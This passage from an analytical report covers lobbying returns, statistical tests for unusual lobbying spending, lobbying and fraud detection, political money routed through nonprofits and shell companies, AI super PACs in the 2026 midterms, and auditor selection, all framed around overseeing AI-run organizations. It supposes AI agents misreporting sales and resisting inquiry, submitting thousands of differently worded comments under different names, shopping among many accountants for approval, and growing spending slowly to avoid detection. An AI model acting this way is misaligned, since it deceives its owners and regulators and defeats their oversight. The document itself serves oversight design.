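The large estimates tend to come from successful campaigns, because a failed campaign leaves no tax savings to count. The Christian Science Monitor quoted Mazza himself warning that nobody knows whether the return on the 2004 law was normal, because the benefits of lobbying are usually impossible to measure. Researchers could measure them in that case because companies had to disclose how much money they brought home. The timing was also unusually favourable because Congress was repealing an export subsidy, which gave it about $50 billion to spend on other tax relief.

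Companies lobby when they expect to gain, as de Figueiredo and Richter point out in their survey, so the returns of the 10% that lobby probably overstate what the other 90% would earn. An average return can also hide differences among those that lobby. The survey describes a study in which universities that lobbied Congress received larger grants if their own representative sat on a committee that controls spending, but lobbying had no detectable effect for the rest.

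Even a result across many companies can be hard to use. Richter, Samphantharak and Timmons (2009), in *Lobbying and Taxes*, found that American companies that lobbied more in one year paid lower effective tax rates in the next. According to their summary, 1% more lobbying lowers the rate by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points. This cannot hold for larger changes, since a company paying 30% would owe nothing after raising its lobbying by 19% to 60%, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Sonecon's *Political Contributions and Their Effect on Shareholders* (2012) gives a figure of $6 to $20 in tax benefits for each extra dollar spent on lobbying, apparently from the same research.

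None of these estimates covers all the effects of lobbying. Kang notes that the mere presence of interest groups in Washington may keep some policies off the agenda, and her data do not include bills that were never introduced.

Lobbying therefore seems to be profitable for many of the companies that choose it, though the return is probably far below $220 per dollar spent. An AI agent instructed to maximize profit could reasonably conclude that its organization should lobby. This might surprise its owners, but they would have trouble arguing that the agent had ignored their goal.

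### How to tell whether spending is unusual

An overseer could use the lobbying spending of similar companies to predict what an organization would normally spend, then measure how far its actual spending is from that prediction. Comparing logarithms makes sense because companies' spending differs by multiples. On a log scale, a company that spends three times its predicted amount counts as equally unusual whether the prediction was $100,000 or $10 million.

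Suppose the prediction is $1 million and the standard deviation of the log residual, a measure of how widely healthy companies scatter around their predictions, is 0.8. Both numbers are invented for illustration. The distance from the prediction, in standard deviations, is:

ln(actual spending ÷ predicted spending) ÷ 0.8

| Actual spending | Logarithm of the ratio | Standard deviations above prediction |
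|---|---:|---:|
| $3 million | 1.10 | 1.4 |
| $10 million | 2.30 | 2.9 |

If the residuals follow a bell curve, about 25 of every 300 healthy companies that lobby will spend at least three times their predicted amount, and fewer than one in 300 will spend ten times that amount. So if a company is predicted to spend $1 million, spending $10 million calls for an explanation, but $3 million hardly justifies an inquiry.

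A real baseline may be less precise than this. If the logarithms of spending follow a bell curve, the gap between the average and median spending that Kerr and colleagues reported implies that those logarithms have a standard deviation of about 1.5. Knowing a company's sales would reduce it only slightly. At that value, even $10 million is about 1.5 standard deviations above the prediction, and many healthy companies would spend that far above their own predictions.

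Adding a company's own past spending should make the prediction much more precise, but it also makes slow growth hard to detect. If an organization raises its lobbying spending by 30% every year, each year's spending is only about 0.3 standard deviations above the previous year's, using the original 0.8. After nine years, it spends more than ten times its starting amount, though no single year looked unusual. An overseer should therefore also compare current spending with a fixed earlier year.

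New, fast-growing companies cause the opposite problem. They have little or no history, and last year's sales are a poor guide to a company that has since tripled in size. Healthy companies also spend more as they gain experience. Among companies that began lobbying during the period Kerr and colleagues studied and kept going, median spending rose from $74,000 a year to about $200,000. A baseline fixed in the first year would put that ordinary increase 1.2 standard deviations above the prediction. A young company may also face the first serious law about its product, and de Figueiredo and Richter report wide agreement that companies lobby more when more is at stake.

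Companies that develop AI, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, are an imperfect comparison for an AI-run organization that lobbies on AI policy, because they are run by people and the younger ones have grown too fast to provide a stable baseline. An AI-run organization may also have high sales and almost no employees, so its lobbying would look excessive from the start if predicted from headcount.

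Even a large, well-measured anomaly shows only that the spending is unusual. The organization may have a large tax bill at stake, or it may be hiding fraud. Its lobbying reports list the subjects it raised, and its owners can say whether they approved the budget. If the owners approved it, even very large spending is probably ordinary political activity.

### What public comments add

AI agents that write briefings for almost nothing could lobby heavily on a small budget, so spending would be a poor measure of how much they lobby. Official reports would show the subjects they lobbied on but not the arguments they made. Comments on proposed rules reveal more, because anyone can read them.

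The comments on AI policy that Tran and colleagues collected give some idea of what is normal. About half of the comments from businesses cited something the business itself had produced, a rate not reliably different from that of other groups. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of all such self-citations, and these 38 included civil society groups and universities as well as companies.

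Tran and colleagues estimated that the middle 95% of organizations cited themselves at between 0.17 and 5.85 times the typical rate, after adjusting for type of organization, comment length and total citations. An AI-run organization that cited its own work five times as often as its peers would therefore still fall within the normal range. An overseer would learn more by checking whether the cited work was sound. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of the citations were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38% for universities, though the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

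Comments are also an uncertain measure of influence. Tran and colleagues describe Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies may acknowledge comments mainly to protect a rule in court. Tran and colleagues also cite research that found businesses have disproportionate influence on final rules. Their own data cannot show how much comments influence rules, because many of the AI proposals have not led to any regulation.

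The baseline also covers only fairly long, distinct comments. Tran and colleagues discarded 10,452 comments shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, and removed mass campaigns by looking for nearly identical wording. AI agents could write a thousand comments with no sentence in common and submit them under different names, and this kind of filter would count them as a thousand separate opinions.

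## Do lobbying and political connections delay the detection of fraud?

Lobbying may help a company's managers hide fraud. Managers who publish false accounts usually deceive the shareholders they work for, so accounting fraud is one of the clearest forms of drift in a human-run company. Most of the research is on American companies, all run by people, and on the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that polices their financial reports.

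### Frauds at companies that lobby

Yu and Yu (2011), in *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection*, compared companies' lobbying reports with large frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. Frauds at companies that lobbied went undetected for 117 days longer, and regulators were 38% less likely to be the ones who detected them. Fraudulent companies spent 77% more on lobbying than other companies, and 29% more during their frauds than at other times.

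An earlier draft, *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Yu and Yu, 2008), explains how they reached these figures. The 205 cases came from shareholder lawsuits that settled for at least $2.5 million, all against companies with at least $750 million in assets. The average fraud lasted 711 days at the 68 companies that lobbied and 594 days at the 137 that did not. If lobbying made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, which is weak evidence by the usual standards. The 93-day gap between the medians was more reliable.

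Large companies are more likely to lobby, but frauds at larger companies in this sample were detected sooner, so size does not seem to explain why companies that lobbied took longer to catch. The gap between companies that lobbied and those that didn't grew when Yu and Yu compared similar companies.

| Comparison | Simple difference | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Length of fraud, companies that lobbied against those that did not | 117 days longer | about 300 days longer |
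| Share of frauds that regulators found first, same groups | 7 percentage points lower | 13 percentage points lower |
| Yearly lobbying, fraudulent companies against others that lobbied | $1.51 million more | $457,000 more |
| Yearly lobbying, fraud years against other years at the same companies | $470,000 more | $455,000 more |

Much of the 77% difference reflects the size and industry of the fraudulent companies, and after adjustment it falls to about 23% of what other companies spent. The 29% figure hardly changes, but the "other years" used for comparison include those after the fraud came to light, when a company may be bankrupt or fighting lawsuits. Part of the difference could therefore be a fall in lobbying after the scandal.

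The 38% figure is based on few cases. Regulators were first to find about 8 of the 68 frauds at companies that lobbied and 26 of the 137 at the others. At the rate for the other companies, they would have been first to find about 13 of the 68, so the result depends on roughly five frauds. The figure also measures only who found each fraud first. If analysts and journalists watched the companies that lobbied more closely, the regulators' share would fall even if the regulators were no less alert.

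### What a hazard rate measures

Yu and Yu also compared hazard rates. The hazard rate here is the chance that a still-hidden fraud comes to light in the next short period. If 100 frauds are under way on 1 January and five come to light that month, the hazard rate for January is 5%. If four of the remaining 95 come to light in February, February's rate is about 4.2%.

If an undetected fraud's chance of exposure were the same every day, that chance would be 0.168% for frauds that last 594 days on average and 0.141%, or 16% lower, for those that last 711 days on average. After two years, 29% of the first group and 36% of the second would still be undetected.

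In reality the hazard changes as a fraud goes on. Yu and Yu therefore used the Cox model, which allows any pattern over time but assumes that each characteristic of a company multiplies the hazard by a constant:

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard on day t for a company whose characteristics all equal zero. Each x is a characteristic, such as size, and each β measures its effect. For lobbying, x is 1 if the company lobbied and 0 if it did not. If β for lobbying were −0.5, an invented value, lobbying would multiply the hazard by exp(−0.5), or about 0.61, throughout the fraud. Yu and Yu's estimate of this β was negative and statistically significant. They got similar results with a second model, and when they used the amount each company spent on lobbying instead of the yes-or-no measure.

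### How lobbying could cause the delay

A company can lobby the agencies that might investigate it, or lobby for rules that make its accounts harder to question. Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001 after a huge accounting fraud, had lobbied to keep certain debts off its books. Lobbying could also delay the discovery of fraud without influencing any overseer. Poor results often prompt people to examine a company's accounts, so a company that improves its results by winning a subsidy or keeping out a competitor may postpone that scrutiny.

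Managers gain from the delay because they have more time to sell their shares. In Yu and Yu's sample, insiders at companies that lobbied sold an average of $440 million in shares during the fraud, compared with $117 million at the others. Yu and Yu also calculated that a 90-day delay was worth about $36 million to an average company, after lobbying costs, because its share price fell later. But only shareholders who sell before the fall receive that gain, and whoever buys their shares takes the loss.

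CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are CEO Political Donations Linked to the Risk of SEC Enforcement Actions?* reports that chief executives' personal political donations rose 88.9% in years in which the SEC later found misconduct had occurred. Donations jumped in the first year of the misconduct and went mainly to candidates for the House of Representatives, who face election every two years and so always need money soon. Donations to presidential candidates showed no detectable increase. When the SEC pursued a company, it was less likely to sue a chief executive who had donated more.

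This is closer to evidence of drift than a company's lobbying budget is, because the money seems to protect the manager personally. The company's lobbying reports would not show it.

### Enforcement and penalties

Once a fraud is discovered, the SEC must still decide whether to bring a case and what penalty to seek. *Political connections and SEC enforcement* (Correia, 2014) found that American companies with long-term political connections, built through donations and lobbying, were less likely to face SEC enforcement and received lower penalties when they did.

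The effect was stronger when the money went to politicians well placed to put pressure on the SEC, since Congress sets the agency's budget and oversees its work. Money spent on lobbying the SEC directly, or on lobbyists who had once worked there, also had a stronger effect than other lobbying. This makes influence a more plausible explanation, because the recipient should matter little if political spending is merely a sign of a well-run company with little to punish. However, companies choose whom to pay, and those that pay former SEC staff may also get better advice on complying with the rules.

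Wu and Yan (2026) studied the American law against bribing foreign officials in a more recent paper, *Does Political Connection Mitigate the Sanctions for Corruptions?* They found that politically connected companies received milder sanctions, and that the difference was larger when the bribes were larger. The authorities were also less likely to disclose who had prosecuted a politically connected company.

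### More review and less enforcement

Heese, Khan and Ramanna (2017) found in *Is the SEC captured?* that SEC staff review politically connected companies more closely, the opposite of what we would expect if connections simply made the SEC look away. Staff must examine every listed company's filings at least once every three years, and if they have concerns, they send a comment letter that the company must answer. The average letter raised nine topics and took 67 days to resolve.

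Heese and colleagues looked at letters about the annual reports of 5,848 companies from 2005 to 2012. They matched companies that donated through political action committees with similar companies that did not. The donors had a 38.5% chance of receiving a letter in a given year, compared with 33.7% for the others. Companies that lobbied had a 35.7% chance, compared with 32.5% for those that did not. Connected companies also had to answer questions on more topics, in more rounds and over a longer period, and senior staff were more often involved.

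The researchers could match only 768 of the 4,301 yearly observations of donors, because large donors have few close counterparts that don't donate. The matched figures are therefore weak evidence about the biggest companies, though the full sample gave a similar result. Another problem is that a company that receives awkward letters has a reason to start lobbying. To reduce this problem, Heese and colleagues replaced each company's actual political spending with a prediction based on voter turnout in its state and its peers' political spending. Connected companies still received more letters when the researchers used these predictions.

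Closer review could lead to less enforcement. Suppose ten connected companies and ten others misstate their revenue. SEC staff write to six of the connected companies and four of the others, and all ten correct their misstatements. That leaves four connected companies and six others to become enforcement cases. Counting only those cases would suggest that the SEC favours connected companies, even though it was stricter with them. Heese and colleagues consider this the most likely explanation, and suggest that reviewers may treat political connections as a warning sign.

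But different people make the two decisions. SEC staff send comment letters without direct influence from the commissioners, who are political appointees and vote on enforcement in closed meetings. Wary reviewers and lenient commissioners would together produce more letters and fewer cases. Early correction also explains the lower penalties less well, because those penalties fell on companies whose problems had already reached enforcement. Both explanations may be partly right, and separating them would require following similar violations from the first letter to the final penalty, not just counting letters and cases.

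### Frauds that nobody finds

Yu and Yu's sample included only detected frauds, so they could compare how long companies' frauds took to be detected but not how many were never detected. A hazard model can normally account for cases that are still open, such as patients who are alive when a medical trial ends, but it could not do so here because nobody had a list of undetected frauds.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) uses the collapse of the auditor Arthur Andersen to estimate how many corporate frauds there are. Andersen's clients included Enron and about a fifth of large listed American companies. After the Enron scandal destroyed Andersen, new auditors, journalists and investors examined its former clients with unusual suspicion. The paper counts only frauds that began before the collapse, since the extra scrutiny could not have deterred those.

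Suppose, as an invented example, that such frauds came to light at 3% of Andersen's former clients and 1% of other companies. If fraud had been equally common in both groups, ordinary scrutiny would have caught at most a third of it. The true share could be lower, since even suspicious auditors miss some fraud. The researchers' actual best estimate was also about a third, with a 95% confidence interval of 24% to 45%. They estimated that one large listed company in ten commits securities fraud in an average year.

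The method assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other auditors' clients. Earlier studies give this some support, despite how the firm ended, because they found that its clients did not correct their accounts more often than similar companies. The detection rate ranged from 29% to 52%, depending on the definition of misconduct. Most of the cases ended in settlements, so strictly speaking they are alleged frauds.

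Yu and Yu argued that few frauds at large companies stay hidden, because lawyers have so much to gain from suing such companies. Dyck and colleagues' estimate also covers large companies, so it weakens this argument considerably. It also implies that about 7% of the companies with no known fraud were committing one, and Yu and Yu presumably counted some of these as honest.

Undetected frauds could distort the 117-day figure in either direction. If lobbying keeps some frauds secret for good, the longest delays are missing from the data and the real effect is larger. But if frauds at companies that don't lobby either come to light within a year or never do, because nobody keeps looking, then all the known frauds at those companies would be short. Companies that lobby would seem better at hiding fraud only because their longer frauds are eventually exposed and counted.

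The study of chief executives' donations has a similar gap because its sample consists of misconduct that the SEC had identified. If donations prevent enforcement, the chief executives who benefited most would not appear in that sample.

### Evidence from close elections

Companies choose whether to seek political connections, and a reckless chief executive might both cheat and court politicians. Adjusting for company size or industry doesn't remove this source of bias. Comparing companies whose allies narrowly won an election with companies whose allies narrowly lost largely does, because a margin of a few hundred votes is mostly luck.

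Jennings, Kartapanis and Yu (2021), in *Do Political Connections Induce More or Less Opportunistic Financial Reporting?*, studied close congressional elections involving politicians with influence over the SEC. They examined whether companies whose connections improved relative to others' after the vote changed how opportunistically they reported, meaning how far they used the freedom in accounting rules to make results look better than they were. If these companies expected protection from the SEC, they should have reported more opportunistically. They showed no sign of doing so, and there was some evidence that they reported less opportunistically. Jennings, Kartapanis and Yu think the companies expected closer scrutiny from the SEC, which fits the results on comment letters.

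This is stronger causal evidence than a comparison of companies that do and don't lobby. But it concerns how companies report, whereas Yu and Yu studied how long fraud stays hidden. An ally's victory might make most managers more careful while still protecting the few already committing fraud. An ally's victory also differs from hiring a lobbyist, because a company can ask its lobbyist to take up a particular investigation.

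In another study of close elections, the economist Quoc-Anh Do and colleagues found that when a politician narrowly won, companies connected to his former classmates lost 3.2% of their share value within a week. They attribute the fall to the greater scrutiny of higher office, which makes favours riskier. If they are right, investors before the election thought the connection brought valuable favours. The study therefore supports both the worry about favouritism and the idea that public attention limits it.

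The effect of lobbying may also depend on the period. McCarten's (2018) doctoral thesis, *Securities Class Actions as Disciplinary Mechanisms*, found that managers of companies that lobbied got away with misconduct for longer up to 2004, as in Yu and Yu's data. From 2005 on, lobbying made no difference to how long detection took. McCarten credits the change to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial oversight after Enron. Other things also changed in those years, so the timing alone cannot show that the law was responsible.

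*Political connections, tacit power and corporate misconduct* (McCarten, Diaz-Rainey and colleagues, 2022) looked at donations as well as lobbying and found that connected companies' misconduct lasted longer before shareholders sued, and that the settlements were larger. It would therefore be too early to say that the delay ended in 2005, but a figure from 1998 to 2004 is also a poor guide to lobbying's effect now.

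### What a rise in lobbying tells an observer

A rise in lobbying is at most weak evidence of fraud. The 29% increase that Yu and Yu found is an average across 57 companies, and an increase of that size at a single company would be hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in its lobbying budget.

Knowing whom the organization is lobbying, and about what, is more informative. Correia's results suggest paying particular attention to money directed at the agency that could punish the organization, or at the politicians who control that agency. If an AI-run organization begins lobbying its securities regulator a month after its auditor questions the accounts, its owners should ask who authorized the lobbying and why it started then. The answer may be innocent, since an organization under investigation is entitled to argue its case.

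Official lobbying reports can miss attempts to influence regulators. Libgober and Carpenter point out in *Lawyers as Lobbyists* that exceptions in American disclosure law let many powerful advocates who approach regulators describe their work as legal services. An organization could therefore report steady lobbying while its legal bills rise sharply, so its owners would need to check both.

AI systems may also have different motives from the managers in these studies, who had shares to sell and could face prosecution. An AI agent normally has neither reason to hide a fraud, but it might still misreport sales if its instructions reward reported growth, and then resist an inquiry that would lower the figures. Such an agent usually has no money of its own, so any political spending it arranged would probably come from the organization's accounts, where the owners are more likely to find it than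 they are to find a chief executive's personal donations.

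## Can political money be traced through trade associations and nonprofits?

A company can pay other groups to influence elections or officials without its name appearing in any lobbying report. American law requires most of these groups to disclose some information, but they report to different agencies at different times, and few have to name the original source of the money.

### One dollar's route to an election

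Suppose a delivery company wants Congress to relax the rules on delivery robots. In January 2026, it pays $1 million to its trade association, a nonprofit that represents companies in an industry. The association passes the money to a social welfare nonprofit (a 501(c)(4) in the tax code), which may take part in politics as long as that is not its main activity. The nonprofit pays a shell company, which exists on paper but does little or no business. The shell company gives the money to a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates or plan its advertising with them.

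| Who holds the dollar | What it must disclose | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Its lobbying, but not most payments to nonprofits | Congress | Every quarter |
| Trade association | Grants above $5,000, but not what each member paid | The tax authority; the public can see the return | Up to 10½ months after its financial year ends |
| Social welfare nonprofit | Grants above $5,000, but usually not its donors | The tax authority; the public can see the return | Up to 10½ months after its financial year ends |
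| Shell company in Delaware | Its name and a registered agent, but not its owners | The state | When it forms |
| Super PAC | Donors and payees above $200 | The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which publishes the reports | Monthly or quarterly in an election year, and shortly before elections |

The association could file its 2026 tax return as late as November 2027, a year after the election. The return would show a grant to the nonprofit but not who supplied the money. If the nonprofit records its own payment as a consulting fee, its return may not name the recipient, because it has to list only its five highest-paid contractors. A voter who looks up the super PAC before the election will find an unfamiliar company listed as its donor.

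The last step is illegal if the shell company is passing on someone else's money, because federal law forbids giving in another person's name. The Washington Examiner's *Republicans pull cash through shell company acting illegally, complaint says* (2024) described one suspected case. A company called Ardleigh Impact was incorporated in Delaware in October 2023 and had given almost $2.6 million to six political committees by the following March. The watchdog group Campaign Legal Center argued that such a new company was unlikely to have earned that much.

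A super PAC can also legally delay disclosure by choosing when to form and spend. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* describes how one, Lead Left, used the reporting deadlines to keep its donors' names secret until after the primaries it was trying to influence.

There is a serious argument for letting some donors stay anonymous. In 1958, the Supreme Court protected the membership list of the NAACP, a civil rights organization, because people in Alabama had lost jobs and faced violence when their membership became known. Requiring every nonprofit to disclose all its donors would also expose people like them. The argument is weaker for a large company, which is less vulnerable to such retaliation, but companies and individuals can give through the same type of nonprofit.

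### How FirstEnergy's payments came to light

The Ohio power company FirstEnergy used nonprofits to pay for a state law to rescue two nuclear plants owned by a subsidiary. Federal prosecutors said that the company and its affiliates paid about $60 million to Generation Now, a social welfare nonprofit that the politician Larry Householder secretly controlled. Some of the money first passed through Partners for Progress, another nonprofit that FirstEnergy funded.

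Generation Now helped elect candidates who then made Householder speaker of the Ohio House in January 2019. That July, the legislature passed a law that would have charged electricity customers more than $1 billion to support the plants. When opponents tried to force a referendum, more of the money went into stopping them.

A man who worked for the referendum campaign told the FBI that someone had offered him money for inside information, and he recorded later conversations for its agents. The agents also obtained bank records and recordings of phone calls. Prosecutors announced charges in July 2020. A year later, FirstEnergy agreed to pay a $230 million penalty and admitted that it had used nonprofits to conceal payments for the benefit of public officials. A jury convicted Householder in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison.

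The case depended on an informant and on records that only investigators could demand. FirstEnergy's board dismissed the chief executive in October 2020, saying he had violated company policies. By the board's account, this was drift, even though the law would have brought the company a lot of money.

### Charitable grants that follow committee seats

Researchers can compare thousands of public records, though they cannot demand bank records. Many large American companies give to charity through their own foundations, whose tax returns list each grant above $5,000. *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) compared these grants with the work of congressional committees. For each company and each member of Congress, it counted the issues the company lobbied on that the member's committees also handled.

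When a member took on more of these issues, the company's foundation gave more to charities in that member's district. When a member left Congress, grants to the district fell and later recovered, which makes sense if the newcomer started with less influence. The same pattern appeared in contributions from the company's political action committee (PAC), which collects money from employees and gives it to candidates. The researchers compared changes over time within each company-district pair, so a company's lasting attachment to a city cannot explain the results.

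A nonprofit was more than four times as likely to receive a grant from a corporate foundation if a politician sat on its board, controlling for the nonprofit's size, state and field.

To estimate how much corporate charity is political, Bertrand and colleagues assumed that PAC contributions are entirely political. In their data, a 10% rise in shared issues went with a rise of about 6.4% in PAC contributions but only 0.4% in charitable grants. In their model, the ratio of the two responses gives the political share of charity:

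0.040 ÷ 0.637 ≈ 6.3%

American companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014. If 6.3% of that was political, it came to about $1.13 billion, which is 2.5 times their annual PAC contributions and about 35% of federal lobbying spending. The 6.3% estimate assumes that a committee seat makes a dollar of PAC money and a dollar of charity more useful by the same proportion. If the increase is twice as large for PAC money, the political share doubles to 12.6%. The $1.13 billion is a rough guess, since nobody has to report this kind of giving. It also applies a result from the foundations of very large companies to all corporate giving, including that of small local businesses.

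A politically motivated grant may still pay for a good food bank. The study did not measure what companies gained from their grants, so it shows whom they tried to please but not whether the grants changed any law.

### What text and timing reveal

Grants can also influence the comments that regulators receive. An agency that reads similar arguments from a soft drink company and a dentists' association will probably take the dentists more seriously. It may not know that the company's foundation gave the dentists money last year.

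In *Hall of Mirrors* (2021), Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues matched corporate foundation grants to comments on proposed federal rules from 2003 to 2016. Their data covered 892 companies and 11,002 nonprofits that had received corporate grants. A nonprofit was 76% more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had given it money in the preceding year.

The researchers then used software to compare the wording of the comments. A company's recent grant recipients wrote comments closer to its own than other nonprofits did on the same rule. The software also checked that the recipients were not using similar words to argue the opposite position.

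Similar wording alone would prove little, because a company and a charity may have agreed for decades or borrowed from the same trade association's draft. Bertrand and colleagues also compared each pair's comments across years. The comments were most alike in the year after a grant, which long-standing shared views cannot explain. The connection appears only when someone matches the grants in tax returns with the charities' comments to the regulator by date.

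The result could still mean either that the charity changed its position for money or that the company looked for a charity that already agreed with it on that rule and helped it speak up. The researchers find the second explanation possible but demanding, since the company would have to keep finding new allies just as each issue arose. One of their examples looks more like the first. After the Coca-Cola Foundation gave a dentists' association $1 million, the association stopped calling soft drinks a significant factor in tooth decay and began describing the evidence as unclear.

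A regulator who does not know that a company funded a charity will give the charity's comment too much weight as independent support for the company's position. When a company's recent grant recipients had also commented on a proposed rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's own comment and more likely to cite the company. This suggests the company received more attention, though not necessarily a more favorable rule.

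The method works only for grants that leave a record. The study had to leave out companies' direct gifts to charities and large gifts from their executives, because nobody can trace either systematically. A company that particularly wants to hide a grant will presumably use one of those channels. AI systems that can phrase one argument in many ways would also make the wording a poorer clue, but the timing would still be informative.

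### After an accusation of fraud

If companies choose political spending channels partly for privacy, those with damaged reputations should move towards less visible ones. Paparcuri (2021), in *Firm Misconduct and the Structure of Political Spending*, tested this using 198 shareholder lawsuits that accused American companies of fraud. She compared the accused companies' political activity in the year of the lawsuit and the next two years with that of other politically active companies between 2001 and 2016.

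Accused companies' total political spending did not change consistently, but they made fewer PAC contributions and lobbied more. PAC reports list each candidate who receives money, while lobbying reports list only the institution lobbied, such as the Senate. Accused companies also used more outside lobbyists and spent more through subsidiaries, whose names may not identify the parent company. Their scores on an index of voluntary political disclosure fell by about 13 points out of 100.

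Some of these results are weak. The increase in subsidiary spending could plausibly be due to chance, and an apparent fall in lobbying by companies' own staff disappeared when Paparcuri compared accused companies with others that were equally likely to be sued. The fall in PAC contributions disappeared when she looked only at the years after 2010. The lawsuits also only allege fraud, though she excluded those that were dismissed.

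The shift may not have been the companies' choice. Candidates may refuse money from a company publicly accused of fraud, which would lower the company's PAC contributions even if it had nothing to hide. The fall in voluntary disclosure is harder to explain this way, because a company decides for itself what to publish. An overseer may therefore learn more from a sudden change of channel after an accusation than from a change in total spending. The study could not show whether accused companies also gave more to social welfare nonprofits, where the money would have been hardest to find.

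### Two AI networks in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 US midterm elections show how much voters can learn about a well-funded campaign while it is under way. Two networks spent heavily on AI policy: Leading the Future, which wants light regulation under a single national law, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards.

*Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) traced $125 million in donations to Leading the Future. They came from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Leading the Future passed $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Public First Action, the social welfare nonprofit at the centre of the other network, raised $80 million, half of it from the AI developer Anthropic, according to Scripps News.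 It also funds separate super PACs for each party.

The Leading the Future and Public First networks both praised Trump to some voters and criticized him to others, and many of their advertisements did not mention AI. In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) calculated from FEC records that the two networks spent a combined $50.7 million on the primaries. Their largest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had helped write the state's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million opposing him and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Bores lost, though the winner had also campaigned on AI safety.

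Leading the Future's super PACs spent $4.8 million on a Senate race in South Carolina, more than on any other competitive general election race, and their candidate lost in November. Most of the Republicans that either network backed in the closest races also lost. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats over the whole cycle, but we can't tell from a list of winners and losers how many votes the money changed, or whether a legislator who watched the Bores race will now avoid the subject.

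### What the two networks left hidden

Leading the Future's FEC reports name its donors, but its two main affiliates disclosed little about whom they ultimately paid. In May 2026, Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC that 96.8% of Think Big's spending had gone to one new company, Lantern Production Consultants, and 94.4% of American Mission's to another, Summit Ridge Media Group. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reported that both companies had registered in Delaware on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. By late October, Lantern had received $21.3 million and Summit Ridge $17.4 million, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's reporting.

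Campaign Legal Center argues that such new companies could not have provided so many services and must have been passing the money to established firms. Those firms may have wanted to avoid criticism for working against AI regulation, or for working with both parties. Leading the Future has said that its tactics are legal, and nobody has ruled on the complaint. The FEC needs four commissioners to open an investigation or impose a penalty. NOTUS reported that by May it had lacked them for over a year, and it still lacked them in late October. Even a full commission might not help much, since the FEC dismissed an earlier complaint about payments routed through a few companies. Campaign Legal Center (2022) challenged that dismissal in court.

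Public First's super PACs report receiving money from Public First Action, which does not have to name its own donors. Early in the campaign, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from donors whose names were not public. Anthropic's first $20 million could not have been the source, because the company had barred its use in federal elections. By November, according to Koltai's figures, Public First Action had given the super PACs $24.3 million. Anthropic's restriction may matter less than it seems to, because its money can pay for staff and polling, which leaves other donors' money free for elections.

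Transformer noted that Build American AI, a nonprofit that favours the kind of regulation OpenAI's investors want, also conceals its donors. But it was not passing money to super PACs at the time.

People directed the money in both networks. Fox News reported in *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) that the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First's side, and Anthropic announced its corporate donations publicly. The donations are therefore evidence of how people at human-run companies pursue their political aims, and they don't suggest that either company has drifted from its owners' wishes.

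### What remains untraceable

Even a patient reader of every public filing could not find out:

- how much most companies pay their trade associations, or which part of an association's political spending each member funded;
- who gives to most social welfare nonprofits;
- which charities receive money from a company directly or from its executives;
- which firms a super PAC's money finally reaches, if it pays them through an intermediary that does not name them;
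- what the donor and the recipient agreed in private.

Better disclosure would close only some of these gaps. Once an association has put a hundred members' dues into one bank account, no record can show whose dollar paid for a particular advertisement. Bertrand and colleagues warn that stricter rules for visible channels may push money into less visible ones.

An organization's owners can at least see each payment leave its accounts. The residents of the block of flats could require their agents to list every payment to a trade association, charity or political group, and could make each recipient report how it spent the money. Many healthy companies give openly to associations that keep their members' dues private, and the agents might do the same with a property owners' association. Recording that payment as roof repairs would be much stronger evidence of drift, because it would hide the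 payment from the residents too.

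## What happens when the overseen pay, staff or equip their overseers?

Overseers need money, staff and equipment, and the organizations they oversee often provide them. A client can take its fee elsewhere. A company can offer an inspector her next job, or lend its own employees to do her work. A supplier can build the software she uses to read the evidence. Most of these arrangements are lawful and openly agreed, so they can give the overseen influence without the secret side payments in Tirole's model of collusion.

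### Choosing and paying the auditor

Suppose the residents' association wants to leave a doubtful repair bill out of this year's accounts, and one accountant in five would accept that. If the city assigned the accountant, the association would have a 20% chance of approval. If its AI agents can instead describe the bill to five accountants before hiring one, and the five judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, even if all five are honest. A human manager might give up after asking three accountants, but AI agents could write to fifty in an afternoon.

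In a 2000 study, the economist Clive Lennox tested whether British listed companies shopped for opinions in this way. He estimated that companies would have received unfavourable opinions more often if they had made the opposite decision about changing auditors, so their choices seem to have helped them. The result depends on his statistical model, since nobody can observe what opinion a company would have received from an auditor it did not hire.

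Once hired, an auditor also has a fee to lose. In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo pointed out that an auditor who gives in to one client risks her reputation with all the others. Suppose refusing would lose her a client that she expects to bring in $20,000 of profit a year for five years, or $100,000 in total. If a hidden problem has a 10% chance of becoming public, and she would then lose other clients worth $500,000, giving in costs her $50,000 on average, which is less than she would lose by refusing. If her other clients are worth $2 million, giving in costs $200,000 on average and she does better to refuse. A large firm with many clients should therefore be hard to pressure.

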